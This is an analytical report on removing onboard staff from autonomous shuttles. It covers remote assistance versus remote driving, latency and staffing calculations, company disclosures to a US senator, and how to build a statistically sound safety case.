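In its announcement, EasyMile treated the attendant as a "human back-up" that better technology would make unnecessary. There is a reasonable case for this view, because attendants' wages can limit how long a shuttle runs. EasyMile presented its shuttle as suitable for places where transport is expensive to provide, and said operators could adjust the frequency to demand. If paying an attendant means that service ends at 6 p.m., a passenger who needs the shuttle at 9 p.m. can't use it at all.

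Many passengers want a person aboard for other reasons. A technology provider told Knightley and Avis that older and partially sighted people like to sit near the driver for reassurance. A manufacturer said that people who live alone value the human contact. Better braking software would not meet either need. Giles (2026) reported in *'Driverless cars don't see disabled people as people'* that disabled campaigners in London regard driverless taxis as a diversion from making existing public transport accessible.

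Disabled passengers do not all want the same thing, however, and an accessibility organisation told the TRL researchers that a person may want help one day and find it annoying the next. *Compensating for the Absence of a Required Accompanying Person* (2022) emphasises the benefit of travelling independently and proposes designing vehicles to behave as though a caring person were driving, so that people who now need a companion could ride alone. The paper is a draft of how such a system might be organised and gives no evidence that one works.

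Wright cites a YouGov survey for the London committee in which 42 per cent opposed driverless taxis and 29 per cent supported them. The main worries were safety and technical failure, which a more reliable vehicle might reduce. The survey doesn't show how many people would still want an attendant on a vehicle they trusted.

A company could also keep staff on site without putting someone in every vehicle. At the 500 riders a day that Optimus Ride forecast, an attendant on each of the six Navy Yard shuttles would have taken about 11 minutes of paid time per ride. One employee at each end of the loop would have taken less than four. Those two employees could have secured wheelchairs, checked seat belts and helped people board, but they would have needed several minutes to reach a shuttle if a passenger collapsed or a fight started halfway round.

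## What can a remote operations centre do for a shuttle?

A remote operations centre can help most with a shuttle that has already stopped. Its staff can look through the cameras, decide whether the shuttle can pass a fallen branch, talk to the passengers and send someone to the shuttle. They can do very little in the last second before a collision, when a safety driver would already have a foot on the brake. A company that moves its staff from the shuttles to a centre therefore still needs vehicles that avoid collisions by themselves.

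### Monitoring, assistance and driving

*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) classifies remote work by where the worker's input enters the vehicle's software. It divides automated driving into three stages. In the "sense" stage, the system works out where it is and what surrounds it. In the "plan" stage, it chooses a manoeuvre, a path and a speed. In the "act" stage, it controls the steering, motor and brakes. A worker whose input goes only to the first two stages is giving remote assistance, and the system still drives. If the input goes straight to the "act" stage, the worker is driving remotely. The equipment is a poor guide to which job the worker is doing, even when the desk has a steering wheel.

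For example, a shuttle might mistake a shadow for an obstacle. A remote worker could click a button to tell it to carry on, or turn a steering wheel on their desk to show the path they would take. Either would be assistance if the shuttle used the input only to decide what the shadow was. Turning the desk wheel would be remote driving if it also turned the shuttle's wheels.

The difference between remote assistance and remote driving determines who has to avoid hitting people. This is normally the automated driving system under remote assistance and the worker under remote driving. Shi and colleagues describe a case in between, in which a worker tells the vehicle that an object is harmless. The vehicle may then ignore the object, and its collision avoidance may fail if the worker was wrong. They conclude that the worker must keep watching whenever the advice takes the vehicle outside its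 operational design domain. The worker then has part of a safety driver's responsibility, though the remote workstation may not have a brake pedal.

Shi and colleagues do not count remote monitoring as a separate form of remote operation, because someone who only watches does not affect how the vehicle moves. The term is still useful for shuttles, because a centre that can only monitor cannot get a stuck shuttle moving.

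They also cite 2025 work by Wolf and colleagues on brief commands that count as neither assistance nor driving, such as ordering a safe stop or sounding the horn. In the Las Vegas collision, the shuttle stood still for eleven seconds before the lorry hit it. A remote worker who was already watching might have sounded the horn in time, but one who first had to notice an alert and open the video might not have.

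Companies differ in how much they let remote workers do. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies to ask about their remote staff. Aurora, which operates driverless lorries, allows its remote staff only to give advice. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told Markey that Aurora's lorries have no function for remote steering, braking or acceleration. Tesla replied that its staff could drive a robotaxi remotely as a last resort, at no more than 10 mph.

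### One request, from stop to restart

A shuttle with no staff aboard might stop on the Navy Yard loop behind a delivery lorry that is blocking half its lane. The system has found a way past, but it needs permission to cross into the oncoming lane.

The shuttle sends the centre a request with live video and its proposed path. The centre then has to find someone free to answer. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the company's system matches each request with an available agent who has passed a test for that type of request.

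The assistant checks whether anyone is unloading the lorry or about to walk out from behind it. They can approve the path, suggest another, tell the shuttle to wait, or ask site staff to find the lorry's driver.

The scene may change before the answer reaches the shuttle, so the system has to check the path again before moving. Waymo described a car that waited to take a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

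The shuttle then pulls out and passes the lorry while the assistant watches. Once it is back in its own lane, the assistant closes the request and the centre keeps a record for the engineers. Because the system did all the driving, nobody has to hand control back to it. A remote driver would have had to return the shuttle to its mapped path first, as the attendants in Detroit did.

A remote agent can give a vehicle the wrong answer, as happened in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it, and nobody crashed.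 The NTSB's account is preliminary and does not explain the agent's answer.

All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would reject unsafe advice. This safeguard works best for physical hazards, since a car can reject an instruction to drive into a cyclist its sensors have detected. It is weaker when the vehicle needs remote staff to interpret something. The Waymo car requested help because its software could not interpret the signals with confidence, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. A shuttle on an airport apron would have the same problem if it needed remote staff to judge whether a ground worker was waving it forward or telling it to stop.

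### Why a remote worker cannot brake in time

Remote driving adds a delay in each direction, first while the video travels to the worker and then while the brake command travels back. If these add up to 300 milliseconds, a shuttle at 15 mph travels another 2 m before it starts to brake:

*6.7 m/s × 0.3 s = 2.0 m*

The shuttle would need about 17.5 m to stop with an alert driver aboard and about 19.5 m with a remote driver. The extra two metres could mean stopping on a pedestrian crossing instead of just before it.

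A round-trip delay of 300 milliseconds is realistic, because companies usually report the delay in one direction only. Waymo's median one-way delay is 150 milliseconds for its US centres, or 300 for the round trip. For its staff in the Philippines it is 250 milliseconds, or half a second for the round trip, in which a vehicle at 15 mph travels 3.4 m. Waymo does not let these workers drive its cars, but the figures show what to expect from a long-distance connection. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' replies, cites 2019 research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous.

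Delays can also be much longer than usual. May Mobility, which provides driverless transport for cities, reported typical one-way delays of 100 to 140 milliseconds but a worst case of 500. If both directions were that slow at once, a shuttle at 15 mph would travel 6.7 m before the brakes responded.

Understanding the scene takes even longer. Waymo's average time between a request and an answer is "a matter of seconds". In three seconds, a shuttle at 15 mph covers 20 m, more than its total stopping distance with an alert driver aboard. Waymo wrote that it does not design these requests to help avoid collisions in real time.

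Watching one shuttle continuously would save most of those seconds, but the remote driver would still have less information than someone aboard. A safety driver can lean forward to look past a parked van and feel the tyres slip. A remote driver depends on where the cameras are placed and how clear the picture is, and may not see a child standing close to the wheels.

The connection can also fail completely, and then the shuttle has to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre without help. A connection that deteriorates slowly is harder to deal with, because a frozen picture of an empty road may look live. Tesla told Markey that its cars check the connection's quality before they accept remote commands. Mobility Engineering's *Far and Away* reported that Designated Driver, which sells remote driving and assistance systems, used four mobile links from different providers. This protects against the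 failure of one provider, but less well against a power cut that affects all four.

The delay matters less for companies that allow only assistance. Markey's office argued that every millisecond counts when a vehicle in danger needs guidance, but acknowledged that no research or federal standard has established how long a delay would make assistance dangerous. If a shuttle has stopped in a safe place and checks the road again before it moves, another half second makes little difference. In the Austin case, the agent was in the United States and still gave the wrong answer, which a faster connection might not have corrected.

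In a collision in Santa Monica, California, a remote agent could help only after the impact. According to the NTSB, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit a student, who reported minor injuries. The agent then called the emergency services and directed the car to the kerb. At that speed, which is close to a shuttle's, only the car's own braking could reduce the force of the impact.

### Remote drivers' mistakes in Las Vegas

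*Learning from Disengagements* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) provides the best evidence on where remote driving goes wrong. Hans works for Vay, the Berlin company that developed the remote driving system in the study. Between August 2023 and December 2024, 25 newly trained remote drivers drove Vay's cars for 14,292 km on public streets in Las Vegas. Each sat in front of three screens with a steering wheel and pedals, and told a safety driver in the car what they were about to do. The safety driver took over if the remote driver did something else, broke a traffic law or created a possible danger.

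The safety drivers stepped in 183 times because of a remote driver's mistake, or about once every 78 km. On the Navy Yard's 1.1-mile loop, that would be once every 44 laps. In 69 cases, the remote driver did not respond in time to another road user or an obstacle. In 41, the car was leaving its lane, usually to the left. In 35, the remote driver braked too late for a stop sign or traffic light, and in 14, the remote driver misjudged a light changing to red. The remaining 24 had other causes.

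Many of these mistakes happened below shuttle speed. The car was moving at less than 6 mph in 61 per cent of the cases involving other road users or obstacles, and in 44 per cent of the lane departures. Many happened at junctions or during turns. The drivers may have spent a lot of time at such low speeds, and Hans and Adamy do not give mistakes per hour at each speed. Still, the figures are a reason not to assume that a slow shuttle is easy to drive remotely.

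Practice appears to help a great deal. In the three largest categories, drivers with less than 200 km of remote experience needed an intervention about every 38 km, compared with every 290 km for those with more. Most of the improvement came in the first 400 km. But only 16 of the 25 drivers contributed data beyond 500 km, so the later figures would overstate the effect of practice if weaker drivers had dropped out.

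When the less experienced drivers braked too late for signs and lights, they had usually seen them and said so aloud. Hans and Adamy suggest that these drivers had not yet adapted to driving without the physical sensations of being in the car. Further practice would therefore probably help more than a brighter warning on the screen.

The true rate of problems may be higher, because the study left out technical failures and other road users' mistakes. The company also limited the driving to daylight, dry weather, streets with speed limits up to 35 mph and places with a reliable connection. But some interventions may have been unnecessary. Hans and Adamy could not tell how many mistakes would have led to a dangerous situation if the safety driver had waited.

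Shi and colleagues did not measure the drivers' workload or how well they understood the scene, but they cite two other studies from 2025 of these subjects in remote assistants. Walocha and colleagues modelled mental workload from eye movements, skin conductance and heart activity. Schrank and colleagues developed an enhanced display intended to help assistants notice other road users in bad weather. A centre could use a reliable measure of workload to give an overloaded worker a break before their answers got worse.

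### How many people a centre needs

Remote assistance can save staff time because one person can help several shuttles in turn. Suppose a centre looks after ten shuttles, each shuttle sends two requests for help an hour, and a request takes three minutes on average to handle. Two requests an hour is close to the disengagement rate of the Wright Brothers shuttle, although not all of those disengagements would have needed a remote worker.

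The ten shuttles would make 20 requests an hour, which is 60 minutes of work. One operator would fall behind, because requests come at random and the operator cannot use idle minutes in a quiet spell to answer requests that have not yet arrived. In the standard model, where requests keep coming at the same average rate, the queue grows without limit.

A real fleet of ten could never have more than ten shuttles waiting, because a stopped shuttle makes no new requests. Allowing for that, about two of the ten would be stopped at any given time, either waiting for the operator or getting help, which is still poor service.

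Now suppose that two operators share the work. Let *a* be the workload divided by what one operator can handle, so that here *a* = 1. If requests arrive at random and handling times follow an exponential distribution, with many short requests and a few long ones, the share of requests that have to wait is

*P = a² / (2 + a) = 1/3*

With an average handling time *h* of three minutes, the mean wait over all requests is

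*W = P × h / (2 − a) = 1 minute*

Two-thirds of requests get an immediate answer, and the rest wait three minutes on average. A third operator would reduce the mean wait across all requests to about eight seconds, but the company would be paying each of the three to be idle two-thirds of the time.

Under the same assumptions, the savings at the Navy Yard are smaller than they first seemed. Its six shuttles would create 36 minutes of work an hour, so one operator could keep up, but a shuttle needing help would wait an average of four and a half minutes on a loop that takes eight. With two operators, the average wait would fall to 18 seconds. At the 500 daily riders that Optimus Ride forecast, two operators would mean less than four minutes of paid time per ride, compared with about 11 for an attendant in every shuttle. If the company also stationed an employee at each end of the loop, it would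 need four people on duty instead of six.

Larger fleets would save more, especially if one centre served several sites. Remote driving would save less, because every moving shuttle needs its own driver. A service with one remote supervisor per vehicle, as in Tallinn, does not reduce the number of people watching.

The calculation also assumes that each shuttle gets stuck independently of the others. Heavy rain, a faulty software update or a power cut could stop all ten at once. If each request took three minutes, two operators would need 15 minutes to handle all ten, and the last two shuttles would wait 12 minutes for help. It would probably take longer, because an unfamiliar fault takes more time to understand and passengers would be calling the centre too.

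If the mobile network fails, extra remote operators cannot help because they cannot connect to the shuttles, so someone has to go to each one in person. Waymo told Markey that it can move work to another centre if one fails. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told him that it can transfer requests, call in more staff or take vehicles out of service. These measures protect against losing a centre but not against losing the vehicles' connections. To handle lost connections, a private site needs people nearby and shuttles that can wait safely for a long time.

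### What seven companies told a US senator

The replies to Markey describe remote work in 2026 in unusual detail, but most come from companies that operate robotaxis or lorries on public roads. May Mobility, which works with transit authorities, is the closest to a shuttle operator. The table gives one-way delays, some of which come from the companies' later correspondence with Markey's staff.

| Company | Location of remote staff | Delay in one direction | What remote staff may do |
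|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given | Give information and advice |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms; worst case 500 ms | Suggest or approve driving choices |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms to the worker, 80 ms back | Approve or suggest paths; direct a vehicle to stop |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | Give limited advice |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not given | Advise, move a car short distances, drive at up to 10 mph |
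| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from abroad | Advise; in rare cases, move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph |
| Zoox | United States | Worst case 333 ms | Advise and suggest paths |

Waymo added that it had never used its 2 mph function outside training. The function, like Tesla's, is for moving a vehicle that has stopped in a bad place. A shuttle service might want something similar to move a shuttle off a crossing, but the remote worker would need a good view all round the vehicle.

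All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles needed help. Waymo and May Mobility called the figures confidential business information, and May Mobility added that they could mislead because companies measure them differently. That is a good reason not to rank companies by this figure alone, but a company could publish its definition with its figure. Without the figure, nobody outside the company can calculate how many remote staff its fleet needs.

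Waymo was the only one to say how many people it had on duty, about 70 at any time for more than 3,000 vehicles. That is one for every 43 vehicles, although some vehicles will be parked or charging. Waymo also reported 400,000 trips a week, or about 2,400 an hour. Even if its 70 agents were never idle, they could spend an average of at most 1.8 minutes on each trip. That average could mean several brief answers on every ride or one long session on every tenth ride.

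The number of requests can also overstate how much the vehicles depend on people. Waymo wrote that its system resolves the vast majority of requests by itself before an agent answers. A better measure would be the share of requests in which a person's answer changed what the vehicle did. Markey also asked the companies for that figure, but they did not provide it.

Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its vehicles' remote interactions in 2022 but about 6 per cent by 2026. The company credited better lane changes and obstacle avoidance. Without the totals, readers cannot tell whether the vehicles now need less help overall or mostly need help with other things.

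Remote staff's schedules vary widely. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Research on vigilance supports frequent breaks for people who watch continuously, but it may not apply to staff who answer occasional requests. Neither company gave evidence that its schedule kept staff's answers accurate.

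According to the replies, Tesla's remote staff can talk to riders, but Motional's remote assistance agents cannot see or hear inside the vehicle. This protects passengers' privacy, but the agents cannot tell if a passenger has collapsed. A shuttle company that expected its centre to replace an attendant would need to let someone there see and hear inside the cabin, and to include the time they spend on passengers when it calculates how many staff it needs.

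### Two trials that kept someone aboard

Texas A&M University's trolleys in Bryan began receiving remote assistance in August 2019. Over the previous six months, Srikanth Saripalli's team had found that safety drivers intervened most often at four-way junctions and stops. In the first phase, Designated Driver planned to have remote staff authorise the trolleys to proceed there. Later, the staff would also suggest routes around obstacles. Authorising departures was a sensible task to hand to remote staff first, because the trolley was already stationary.

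Accounts differ on whether the Texas shuttle still had a safety driver onboard. Mobility Engineering described it as among the first on public streets to replace its safety driver with a remote operator, but also quoted Saripalli saying that removing the driver was still a goal. MediaPost's *Remote Control Added To Self-Driving Shuttle* (2019) reported that the shuttles still carried safety drivers, and Designated Driver wrote only that its technology would "eventually" replace them. The trial is therefore not evidence that remote staff could do the job alone.

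Asking for permission at every junction would also keep a centre busy. If a shuttle passed four junctions on a ten-minute lap and each request took an operator 15 seconds, the requests would take six minutes of operator time an hour. Each shuttle in the staffing example needs the same amount, and this figure doesn't include time spent dealing with problems.

A pilot at Düsseldorf Airport went further and tested remote driving. The German defence and technology company Rheinmetall, its subsidiary MIRA, the transport operator Rheinbahn and the airport ran the free shuttles on public roads between the airport's railway station and its terminals. Rheinmetall (2026) had first planned to begin in May 2026. According to Rheinmetall's *Teleoperated shuttles begin real-world testing* (2026), the pilot was to run from 13 July to 28 August, for four hours each weekday, with a shuttle about every 30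 to 40 minutes.

Remote drivers worked from a control centre on a business campus beside the station, so distance should have added little to the delay. A trained safety operator stayed aboard each shuttle and could take control at any time. The partners wanted to test how well remote driving worked in traffic, how reliable it was, and whether passengers and professional drivers accepted it. Keeping a safety operator aboard was a reasonable precaution, especially given the mistakes in Las Vegas, but it limits what the pilot can show about running without onboard staff. Judging whether the shuttles could run that way would require knowing how often the safety operators took over and why.

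The arrangement also saved no staff time, since each moving shuttle needed a remote driver as well as the safety operator. Even without the safety operator, a moving shuttle would need as many drivers as an ordinary bus. A company could save time only by having one driver switch from a shuttle waiting at a terminal to another that was ready to leave. Rheinbahn also saw a possible use for remote driving in moving vehicles around its depots, where there are no passengers to look after. The airport's chief executive, Lars Redeligx, hoped to use remotely driven vehicles for logistics on the apron.

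## What would a safety case for removing onboard staff have to prove?

A safety case for running a shuttle without onboard staff has to show that the shuttle is safe enough in a particular place with only remote and site staff to help it. Companies gather most of their evidence while an employee is aboard to correct the shuttle's mistakes, so a clean record may be due to the system driving well or to the employee braking in time.

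### Claim, argument and evidence

A claim is a statement that the company wants others to accept, such as "the shuttle will stop for anyone who steps into the road by the ferry dock". The evidence might be 300 successful stops for a dummy on a test track. In the argument, the company explains why those stops support the claim. It has to show that the dummy moved as ferry passengers do, that the tests covered rain and dusk, and that the test shuttle had the same sensors and software as the ones in service. If all 300 tests took place on dry afternoons, the results may be accurate, but they do not support the claim for a wet evening.

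A safety case supports large claims with smaller ones, so a reviewer can trace a doubtful conclusion back to the test or assumption behind it. *Assuring the safety of automated vehicle trials and testing* (Fowler, 2020) describes the safety case as a live document. The company should state in the safety case when it will update it, for example after a software change or a near miss.

### UL 4600 and PAS 1881

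UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, is an American standard for safety cases for self-driving vehicles. The current third edition dates from March 2023. According to its scope, it is written for vehicles whose driving nobody supervises, and it excludes how alert a safety driver is or how well they take over. It covers infrastructure and support services that affect safety, which on a private site would probably include the owner's parking rules and the staffing of the remote operations centre.

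"We're standardizing the safety case," Phil Koopman, the lead technical contributor to UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, said in Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. The standard does not prescribe brakes or sensors. It gives developers long lists of topics to consider, and they can leave out any that do not apply to their vehicle. The second edition (2022) added a requirement that an occupant be able to get out safely on demand. An airport would have to meet that requirement while still keeping passengers off the apron.

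When UL (2020) published the first edition of ANSI/UL 4600, it said the standard set no pass/fail criteria and no acceptable level of risk. The company has to choose that level. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an independent assessor must check the safety case but may work for the same company. The company does not have to publish the safety case, so people living near a shuttle route could learn that the shuttle met the standard without learning how many crashes the company considered acceptable.

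PAS 1881 is a British specification for trials. BSI published the current edition, *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicle testing and trials* (2026), on 16 March. It requires the company to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", which means taking every precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. BSI lists new requirements for assessing the route, ranking responses to near misses, and proving that staff can rely on the override controls.

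The 2026 edition applies only when a safety driver or operator inside the vehicle can intervene immediately. It does not cover a shuttle with no staff aboard, even if a remote worker watches it continuously. It also does not cover the commercial services without safety drivers that companies could apply to run in Britain from spring 2026, under the *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026).

The 2020 edition allowed remote supervision. According to Fowler, the company had to show that remote supervision was at least as safe as an alert safety driver in the vehicle, with equally good awareness, control and response times. A remote driver with a 300-millisecond delay would struggle to match those response times. Alternatively, a note allowed the company to show that the vehicle could drive reliably within its domain and reach a minimal risk condition without help. A shuttle service would almost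 certainly have needed this alternative.

PAS 1881 now covers trials with staff aboard, and UL 4600 covers vehicles that nobody supervises. A company that wants to remove its onboard staff still has to argue how far its record with them counts as evidence that its vehicles are safe without them.

### A short safety case for the Navy Yard loop

The main claim might be that six shuttles can carry passengers between the ferry dock and the gate with no company staff aboard and no unreasonable risk to anyone. The table breaks this into seven smaller claims.

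| Part | Claim | Evidence | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined domain | The shuttle drives only on the mapped loop, at up to 15 mph, in weather its sensors can handle | Tests at each limit; records of it suspending service when rain got too heavy | It keeps driving after its sensors degrade |
| Hazards | The company knows what could hurt people on this route | Surveys at different hours; the site's accident records; takeover notes | A near miss of a kind nobody had listed |
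| Vehicle response | The shuttle avoids collisions and stops safely after any single fault | Track tests; simulation; deliberate failures of brakes, steering and power | One fault disables both the main and backup brakes |
| Remote support | Staff can help a stopped shuttle, and avoiding a collision never depends on them | Timed drills, including a network failure | The shuttle needs a remote worker to brake |
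| Passenger care | Passengers can board, travel securely, call for help and get out | Trials with older and disabled people; evacuation drills | A wheelchair user has no way to secure the chair |
| Site controls | The owner keeps safe stopping places clear and enforces the speed limit | A signed agreement; unannounced inspections | Lorries regularly park in the stopping places |
| Monitoring | The company will notice if the service becomes less safe and suspend it | Limits set before launch; checks that staff act on them | A limit passes and the shuttles keep running |

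In August 2019 this safety case would have failed at the first row, because the system could not make the three-point turn at the ferry stop. Optimus Ride would have had to finish that feature or persuade the Yard to build a turning circle before it could remove its onboard staff.

The weather limits would also have needed revision. In its 2019 application to test in Massachusetts, Optimus Ride defined moderate rain as less than 10 mm an hour and said its system could generally handle moderate snow, but its table for Boston listed only manual driving in snow. A safety case has to give one limit and show that the shuttle can detect when conditions exceed it, since no safety driver will be aboard to judge the weather.

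A single hazard can involve several rows. To deal with a lorry reversing towards it, as happened in Las Vegas, the shuttle must recognise that the lorry is not going to stop, sound its horn and, if the road behind is clear, back away. Track tests with a lorry approaching from different angles would provide evidence that it can do so. The Yard could also ban lorries from reversing across the loop without someone on foot to guide them, but the company would then need to check that drivers obeyed.

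Some of this evidence has to come from the deployment site. HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023) recommends doing a significant proportion of full-system testing on the actual route, because hazards and effects on traffic differ from place to place. For example, thousands of miles of testing in Boston's Seaport would provide little evidence of how a shuttle would handle the crowd leaving a ferry in Brooklyn.

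After launch, the company has to check whether its assumptions remain true. Edge Case Research (2020), Koopman's company, calls the measurements used for this check *safety performance indicators*. For example, the staffing calculation for the remote operations centre assumed that each shuttle would ask for help twice an hour and that each request would take three minutes. If six shuttles each asked four times an hour, they would create 72 minutes of work an hour, more than one operator could do. The company would then need to add staff or reduce the service, even if nobody had been hurt.

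### Why supervised miles can mislead

Let *h* be the number of situations per mile that the system would mishandle badly enough to crash, and *q* the share of them that onboard staff catch. The crash rate with staff aboard is

*h(1 − q)*

Without staff, the crash rate is *h*. If staff prevent 95 per cent of the crashes the system would have caused alone, then *q* = 0.95 and the supervised record contains only one-twentieth of those crashes. A shuttle that crashes once every 20,000 miles with staff aboard would then crash about once every 1,000 miles without them. If the six Navy Yard shuttles completed a lap every eight minutes throughout the weekday timetable, they would drive about 770 miles a day and, at that rate, crash nearly four times in a working week.

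Tesla's figures for its driver-assistance system, FSD (Supervised), show how much this can matter. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) says Tesla reports about 5.1 million miles per major collision with the system on, compared with 0.7 million for a US benchmark, both excluding highways. If supervisors caught 95 per cent of the system's serious mistakes, the cars alone would have a major collision about every 255,000 miles, which is worse than the benchmark. Nobody outside Tesla knows the true *q*, which could be higher or lower than 95 per cent. The paper concludes that a safety case for a supervised system must evaluate the person and the automation together, which is reasonable as long as a person continues to supervise.

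The share that staff catch can also change as the system improves. Suppose *h* falls from one situation every 1,000 miles to one every 5,000. With less to do, staff pay less attention, and *q* falls from 0.95 to 0.75. The supervised crash rate stays at one every 20,000 miles, even though the system makes a fifth as many serious mistakes. To separate the two changes, the company needs to know what staff caught as well as what they missed.

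### Replaying takeovers in simulation

A company that counted every takeover as a prevented crash would greatly overestimate *h*, because many takeovers, such as those by Mi-Link drivers near kerbs, may prevent nothing.

Engineers can replay each takeover in simulation to find out which ones were necessary. They use the recording from just before the person acted to reconstruct the road, the shuttle and everyone nearby. They then run the same software version from that moment without the takeover and record whether the simulated shuttle hits anything, and at what speed.

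If six of 100 takeovers in 4,000 miles would have ended in a collision, and there were no crashes, the estimate for *h* is six in 4,000 miles, or one every 670 miles. The engineers can calculate this without guessing *q*. But six is a small number, so the true rate could be as high as one every 340 miles at 95 per cent confidence.

The result of a replay can depend on small details. For example, if a pedestrian steps out 12 m ahead of a shuttle travelling at 15 mph, and the shuttle takes half a second to react and then brakes at 3 m/s², it stops about a metre short. If it takes 0.8 seconds to react, it hits the pedestrian at about 5 mph. Engineers should therefore repeat each replay with a range of reaction times, road surfaces and pedestrian movements, and report how often the shuttle hits someone.

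Takeovers in the most dangerous situations may be the hardest to replay. If the sensors missed a child and the safety driver braked, the sensor recording would show an empty road, and a simulation built from it would make the takeover look unnecessary. To find such cases, engineers need an independent record, such as footage from a separate camera or notes that a software operator took at the time. Takeovers made well before any trouble, like those of the Detroit attendants who had learned the shuttle's weak points, also need longer simulations, because engineers have to work out what the shuttle would have done when it reached the difficult place.

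Optimus Ride told Boston in 2018 that its engineers could analyse takeovers in this way. A summary of the results, including the number of miles and the share of takeovers that prevented a collision, would have been better evidence for removing staff than the company's statement that it had had no accidents.

### How much a clean record proves

If crashes happen independently at an average rate of *r* per mile, the probability of driving *n* miles without one is *e*^(−*rn*). To find the highest rate that remains plausible at 95 per cent confidence, set this probability to 5 per cent:

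*e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n*

By the autumn of 2019, Optimus Ride had driven just over 4,000 miles in automated mode on Boston's public roads and reported no accidents. Even if none occurred, the true rate could have been as high as one crash every 1,300 miles. A shuttle that drives 1,000 km a week for a year without a crash provides stronger evidence, but its true rate could still be as high as one every 17,000 km. With one crash in that year, the upper limit would rise to about one every 11,000 km.

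These limits apply to the vehicle and staff together. If Boston's safety drivers caught 95 per cent of the system's serious mistakes, a system that would have crashed every 67 miles on its own could still have produced the clean record. The drivers would have had to prevent about 57 collisions in those 4,000 miles, which the company would surely have noticed. But people outside the company cannot rule out this possibility from the published record, because they do not know the number of takeovers.

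The same formula applies to tests and passengers. Even after the 300 successful stops for a dummy, the failure rate could still be as high as one in 100. If none of the 21,000 passengers who had ridden at the Navy Yard by mid-October 2019 had been injured, the injury rate could still have been as high as one in 7,000 rides. At the forecast 500 riders a day, that would be one injury every two weeks.

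A company also has to count the right miles. Optimus Ride listed 16,000 hours of testing on public roads in Boston, or four hours for every automated mile it had reported there. The company must have spent most of those hours on something other than automated driving, so its 3,500 hours at the Navy Yard can't be converted into miles either. Miles driven with old software count only if the company can show that later changes did not make the system worse.

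Deaths are far too rare for this method. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) assumes that a human driver has a fatal crash about once in a million hours, or once in 30 million miles at 30 mph, and suggests that 30 million miles is enough to show that an automated vehicle is as good. That is too few, because a vehicle with exactly that fatality rate would have a 37 per cent chance of driving 30 million miles without a death, and a slightly worse one would also pass often. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the vehicle is at least as safe as a human driver would take about 90 million miles without a death.

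Simulation can provide some evidence about rare events without the driving needed to observe them on the road. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) uses *importance sampling*, which generates dangerous situations more often than they occur and then corrects for the difference. For instance, engineers could make children run out from behind lorries 1,000 times as often as on the real route, then give each resulting collision one-thousandth of the weight. The calculation still depends on knowing how often children really run out there, and on the simulated sensors failing in the same ways as the real ones.

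### Comparing a shuttle with human drivers

If the benchmark is one major collision every 0.7 million miles, a company would have to drive 2.1 million miles without one to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that its rate was no worse. One shuttle driving 1,000 km a week would take 65 years to cover that distance. The six Navy Yard shuttles, running their full weekday timetable, would take more than ten years, and the company would have replaced both the vehicles and the software by then.

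Even a perfect result would mean little, because the benchmark is a poor fit for a private site. At 15 mph, few collisions are severe enough to count as major, whether a person or a computer is driving, so a shuttle could bump into parked cars every week and still compare well. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* also points out that the average driver's record includes many older cars without modern safety equipment.

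Comparing safety per mile can also be misleading, because a shuttle crossing a busy yard may encounter more pedestrians in one mile than a car does in 20 miles on a quiet suburban road. A comparison of collision rates would also leave out the injuries in Detroit and Columbus, where passengers fell when their shuttles braked.

Comparing vehicles in the same city removes some of these differences. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compares human ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco with automated cars that had a safety driver and with driverless cars. A smaller percentage of the automated cars' crashes caused injuries than of the human drivers' crashes. This does not by itself show that the automated cars injured fewer people per mile, because extra minor crashes would also lower the percentage. Waymo's driverless pilot there had covered about a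 million miles, which is a lot by shuttle standards. Even if it had no major collisions over that distance, its true rate could have been as high as one every 330,000 miles.

A shuttle company would do better to compare its service with the same shuttles driven by people on the same loop at the same hours. Contacts with other vehicles, passenger falls and hard stops happen often enough to compare within months. The site owner may also have records of accidents involving its delivery vans and maintenance carts. This comparison would not measure the risk of a death, which the company would have to estimate from speed, braking tests and simulation.

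### Removing staff in stages

Waymo removed safety drivers gradually. According to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), it made its first fully driverless trip on public roads in 2015, but by early 2020 only 5 to 10 per cent of its 1,000 to 2,000 weekly rides (50 to 200 rides) were driverless. The rest of the fleet continued to collect miles with a person at the wheel. A shuttle company could also take staff off one vehicle before the others, even with a smaller fleet.

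The stages below use illustrative limits. Suppose the company and the site owner agree to accept at most one contact with a person or vehicle per 20,000 miles. By the 3/*n* rule, the company needs 60,000 miles without a contact, which would take six shuttles at least 78 weekdays.

| Stage | Who is aboard | Criterion for advancing | Reason to return to the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent observer | Passengers and one employee with a stop button | 60,000 miles in which the employee never had to prevent a contact | The employee has to prevent a contact |
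| Empty running | Nobody | Every fault ends in a safe stop, and site staff reach every stuck shuttle within ten minutes | A contact, or a stop on a crossing |
| Employees only | Staff riding as passengers | Everyone can board, get help and get out in unannounced drills | Someone cannot get out or reach the centre |
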